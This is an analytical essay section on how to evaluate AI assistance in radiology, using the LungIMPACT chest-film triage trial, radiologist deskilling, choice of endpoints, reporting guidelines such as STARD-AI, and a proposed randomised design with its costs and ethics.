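AI's effect on drafting time can change after the first year. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) covers 185,044 reports from two Beijing hospitals that introduced AI for lung nodules, with CT scans of other parts of the body as a comparison. At one hospital, the average time to draft a chest CT report fell by 0.76 minutes in the first year and by a further 1.83 minutes in the second, a total reduction of about 28 percent. A study that stopped after a year would have found less than a third of that reduction. At the other hospital, drafting took slightly longer in the first year than the comparison scans would predict,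 but the difference was not significant, and there was no second year of data. These results don't show whether the reports became more accurate.

Long use of AI creates a separate problem if it weakens radiologists' unaided reading. Suppose radiologists found 80 percent of cancers before their hospital bought AI and 82 percent once they had it, a gain of 2 points. After some years, they find only 72 percent without AI but still find 82 percent with it. A study that then compares the same radiologists with and without AI will show a gain of 10 points, although patients are no better off than when the gain was 2.

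Yuichi Mori raised this possibility about earlier colonoscopy trials, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

Including the AI alone in the comparison limits how much deskilling inflates the pair's lead, because deskilling doesn't affect the AI's score. If the AI in this example finds 79 percent of cancers by itself, the higher solo score falls only from 80 to 79 percent, and the pair's lead grows from 2 points to 3. But to detect that the radiologists have become worse, researchers need a measurement from before the AI arrived or a group of radiologists who never used it.

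### Time and money

A comparison that ignores reading time favours the pair of radiologist and AI over the AI alone, because only the pair takes up a radiologist's time. It can also favour the pair over the unaided radiologist. If radiologists take ten seconds longer with AI and find one more cancer in 100, they might have found it by looking for ten more seconds without the software. A study in which the pair takes longer should therefore give the unaided radiologists the same time, or compare the pair with two radiologists.

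Costs are hard to attribute when a hospital changes several things at once. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish service that introduced AI for chest films and spent £3.59 more per film. The mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51. But the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through their appointments, so we can't attribute either the extra cost or the seven-day reduction to the software.

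### LungIMPACT and the choice of endpoint

LungIMPACT, a randomised trial by Woznitza and colleagues, tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by sorting the queue of chest films. It ran at five English NHS trusts (groups of hospitals) from July 2023 to December 2024, and the analysis covered 93,326 films requested by general practitioners. Qure.ai's software read every film as soon as a radiographer had taken it. On randomly chosen days, it also moved films it rated abnormal up the queue.

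| Median time from the film | Days with AI sorting | Days without AI sorting |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. If the researchers had measured only that difference, as in the triage simulations described earlier, the trial would have counted as a clear success for AI. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in the announcement from his hospital trust, UCLH (2026), that "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious film, but only 477 scans in the whole trial took place that soon.

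The same team previously cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days by having radiographers report films immediately and sending patients straight to CT. That study was much smaller, with 49 cancers, but it suggests that a faster report helps when the hospital is ready to act on it.

Time to CT was also a difficult endpoint, because many patients had a scan months later for an unrelated reason. These late scans made the median wait for CT longer than the median wait for a diagnosis. Among scans done within 14 days of the film, the median wait was 8 days both with and without sorting.

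AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported interim results from 2,750 scans, in which patients got their CT significantly sooner with AI sorting, after 27 days instead of 32. But in the final analysis of 13,347 scans, the average time with sorting was 0.97 times the time without it, and the confidence interval, from 0.93 to 1.02, included 1 (no difference).

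Woznitza and colleagues are a little too confident when they call the lack of an effect on time to diagnosis conclusive. The interval runs from 0.83 to 1.16, so sorting could still shorten the wait by up to a sixth, or about eight days.

LungIMPACT cannot show whether AI makes readings more accurate, because radiologists and reporting radiographers could see the AI's marks on every film, whether or not the AI had sorted the queue that day. If the marks had helped them find 50 extra cancers, the benefit would have been equal in both arms, and comparing the arms would not have revealed it.

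The trial published measures of the AI's accuracy, such as a sensitivity of 79 percent for nodules, but only for the 28,261 films on which the AI and the report disagreed about at least one finding. Experienced human readers provided the reference standard. These measures exclude films on which the AI and the report agreed about everything, so they don't describe how the AI performs on ordinary films.

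A later breakdown of the 558 patients with lung cancer comes closer to what a test of complementarity needs.

| | Report abnormal | Report normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI abnormal | 450 | 53 |
| AI normal | 22 | 33 |

At face value, the figures mean that people caught 22 of the AI's 55 misses (40 percent) and wrongly overrode 53 of its 503 correct calls (10.5 percent). The AI alone therefore did better, finding 503 cancers, compared with 472 when people checked its readings.

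But "abnormal" here means abnormal for any reason. The AI may have flagged an enlarged heart in a patient whose tumour it missed, and software that flagged every film would have scored 558 out of 558. Woznitza and colleagues also know of only a few cases in which the person reporting made a definite error. Follow-up ended five months after the last films, but patients whose cancer both the AI and the report had missed waited a median of 177 days, nearly six months, for their diagnosis. The trial therefore probably undercounted these missed cancers.

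With 55 misses, the margin of error on the catch rate is 13 points, even with no other problems. Reaching 81 misses would have taken about 137,000 films. The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), gave a target of 150,000 films at eight trusts, but even this well-funded trial fell short.

### A study that could answer the question

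A fairer study could build on the deskilling trial proposed earlier, which randomly assigns 36 radiologists to work with AI and 36 to work without it. The AI would read every film in both groups, but only the first group would see its output. This would add the missing AI-only arm with little extra work, because the study would record the AI's own readings of the same films that radiologists read with its help.

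Suppose each radiologist reads 4,000 chest films in a year. Each group then reads 144,000 films, which at the rates used throughout include 1,440 cancers and 144 AI misses. Those 144 misses are enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 10 points, even after allowing for correlation among misses read by the same radiologist. The study could detect a difference in sensitivity of about two percentage points between the pair and the AI alone. The difference between the pair and the unaided radiologists would have to be about five points to be detected, because different people would be reading different patients' films.

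The researchers would set the AI's threshold in advance, using other films from the same hospitals. By keeping its raw scores, they could also report how many cancers the AI would have found alone with the same number of false alarms as the radiologist and AI together. The comparison would favour the AI if they chose a threshold after seeing the results and presented the AI's results at that threshold as its normal performance.

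Radiologists will know whether they have AI, but the people who judge their work don't have to. A cancer registry would identify every patient diagnosed within two years. A panel would then look at the original film and the later scans, without the report or the AI's output, and decide whether the tumour had been visible. In LungIMPACT, investigators similarly checked the dates of scans and diagnoses without knowing the trial arm, and an independent statistician did the analysis.

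Each radiologist will encounter only about four AI misses a year in ordinary work, so the study also needs test sessions with stored films. A session might contain 200 films, including 40 cancers that the AI actually missed and 60 that it found. The rest would be false alarms and healthy chests. Radiologists in the AI group would read each film once with AI and once without, a month apart and in random order. The researchers would weight the results by how often each situation arises in ordinary work, then compare them with the year's live readings. A large difference would suggest that radiologists behave differently in a test.

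Reading each film with and without the AI lets researchers count how often the radiologist and the AI correct each other's errors. Each result falls into one of eight groups, according to whether the AI, the unaided radiologist and the pair were each right or wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives conditions for complementarity from counts like these, and concludes that it depends on each party's ability to correct the other's errors. A pair that corrects 20 errors and introduces 20 new ones gets the same average score as a pair that changes nothing, even though the first pair made corrections worth learning from.

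The AI group would take these tests after one month, six months and a year, to show whether its members were learning to use the AI or becoming complacent. Both groups would then take the deskilling trial's unaided tests. If the pair's advantage had grown during the year, the unaided tests would show how much of that growth came from radiologists getting worse at reading films without the AI.

New software will probably arrive before the study ends. LungIMPACT used the same version throughout, which makes its results consistent but specific to an ageing product. Researchers can run a new version on the stored films in a few days, but they would have to repeat at least one test session to learn how radiologists respond to it. Repeating the session is worthwhile because *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* reports that people correct a much stronger AI less, an effect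 it calls the "dominance trap".

### What the reporting guidelines require

Current guidelines address parts of this design, but they mostly cover what researchers should disclose, so a study can follow them and still make an unfair comparison.

| Guideline | Used for | Examples of what researchers must describe |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Studies of AI in medical imaging | Origin of the data, reference standard, evaluation design |
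| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Thresholds, reference standard, information available to readers |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with patients | Safety and human factors |
| SPIRIT-AI | Plans for clinical trials | The AI system, its inputs and outputs, and the planned workflow |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of clinical trials | Software version, interaction between people and AI, analysis of errors |

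These summaries draw on *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* and on *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, which compares the guidelines for trials.

STARD-AI is the most relevant guideline for reader studies. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes how more than 240 people helped to develop it, adding or changing 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests. The full list, in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, addresses several of the biases above. Researchers must justify their thresholds and reference standard. They must also state whether the panel had seen the test's results, and whether disease is as common in their data as among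 the patients the product is for.

The checklist doesn't call for a comparison with the AI alone, a second measurement after months of use, or a test after the AI is withdrawn. It calls for a table of the test's results against the reference standard, but the table doesn't have to separate the AI's answer from the radiologist's. This is understandable in a guideline that treats the AI as a diagnostic test, but complementarity involves two readers, and a two-way table can't show it. CONSORT-AI comes closer because it covers how people and AI interacted and where errors occurred, but it also leaves the choice of trial arms to the researchers.

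The COMET Initiative's *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* describes a project to develop more specific advice by agreeing on a core set of outcomes and on design guidance for multi-reader studies. The first addition should probably be the AI-alone result, since it takes little extra work to report and so many studies omit it.

### Cost and ethics

Most of the live readings would happen anyway, so the main extra expense is the test sessions. With 200 films in each session, the full schedule comes to about 100,000 readings. Agarwal and colleagues paid between $7.50 and $13 per case. At $10 per case, the sessions would cost about $1 million. Software licences, the panel and two years of follow-up would add to that.

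A hospital that can't afford this could run the AI for several months before letting radiologists see its output, and compare that output with their reports. This would show how far the errors of the AI and the radiologists overlap, and therefore the most that pairing them could gain, but not how much of that gain the radiologists would achieve.

Consent is a harder problem for a study that withholds AI from some radiologists than it was for LungIMPACT. That trial did not ask patients individually. Notices in the departments explained how to opt out, and one person did. Woznitza and colleagues say they could not include an arm without AI because of this approach. A study that does include one should therefore start in hospitals that have not yet introduced AI, where reading without it is the standard of care. An ethics committee would still have to decide whether notices were enough.

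The silent AI will sometimes flag a cancer that an unaided radiologist has just missed, and leaving that result in a file for two years would be indefensible. In LungIMPACT, 53 patients with lung cancer had a film rated abnormal by the AI but not in the report, and they waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis.

Researchers should save the radiologist's original report for the analysis, then have another radiologist promptly review any film that the AI flagged but the first radiologist reported as normal. In the unaided group, this would mean reviewing at most about 15,600 films a year, or 130 hours of work at 30 seconds each. The reviews would also protect patients after the AI group loses its software. However, they would give patients in the unaided group some of the benefit of AI. The study could still compare how accurately the groups read films, but not how long their patients waited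 or survived.

Radiologists also need protection. Over a year, the researchers would learn which radiologists miss the most cancers and which change correct answers to match the AI. If employers could see those results, few radiologists would volunteer, and those who did might defer to the AI to protect themselves. Before the study starts, the researchers should agree to keep individual scores to themselves unless someone's performance puts patients in danger, and define how poor it would have to be.
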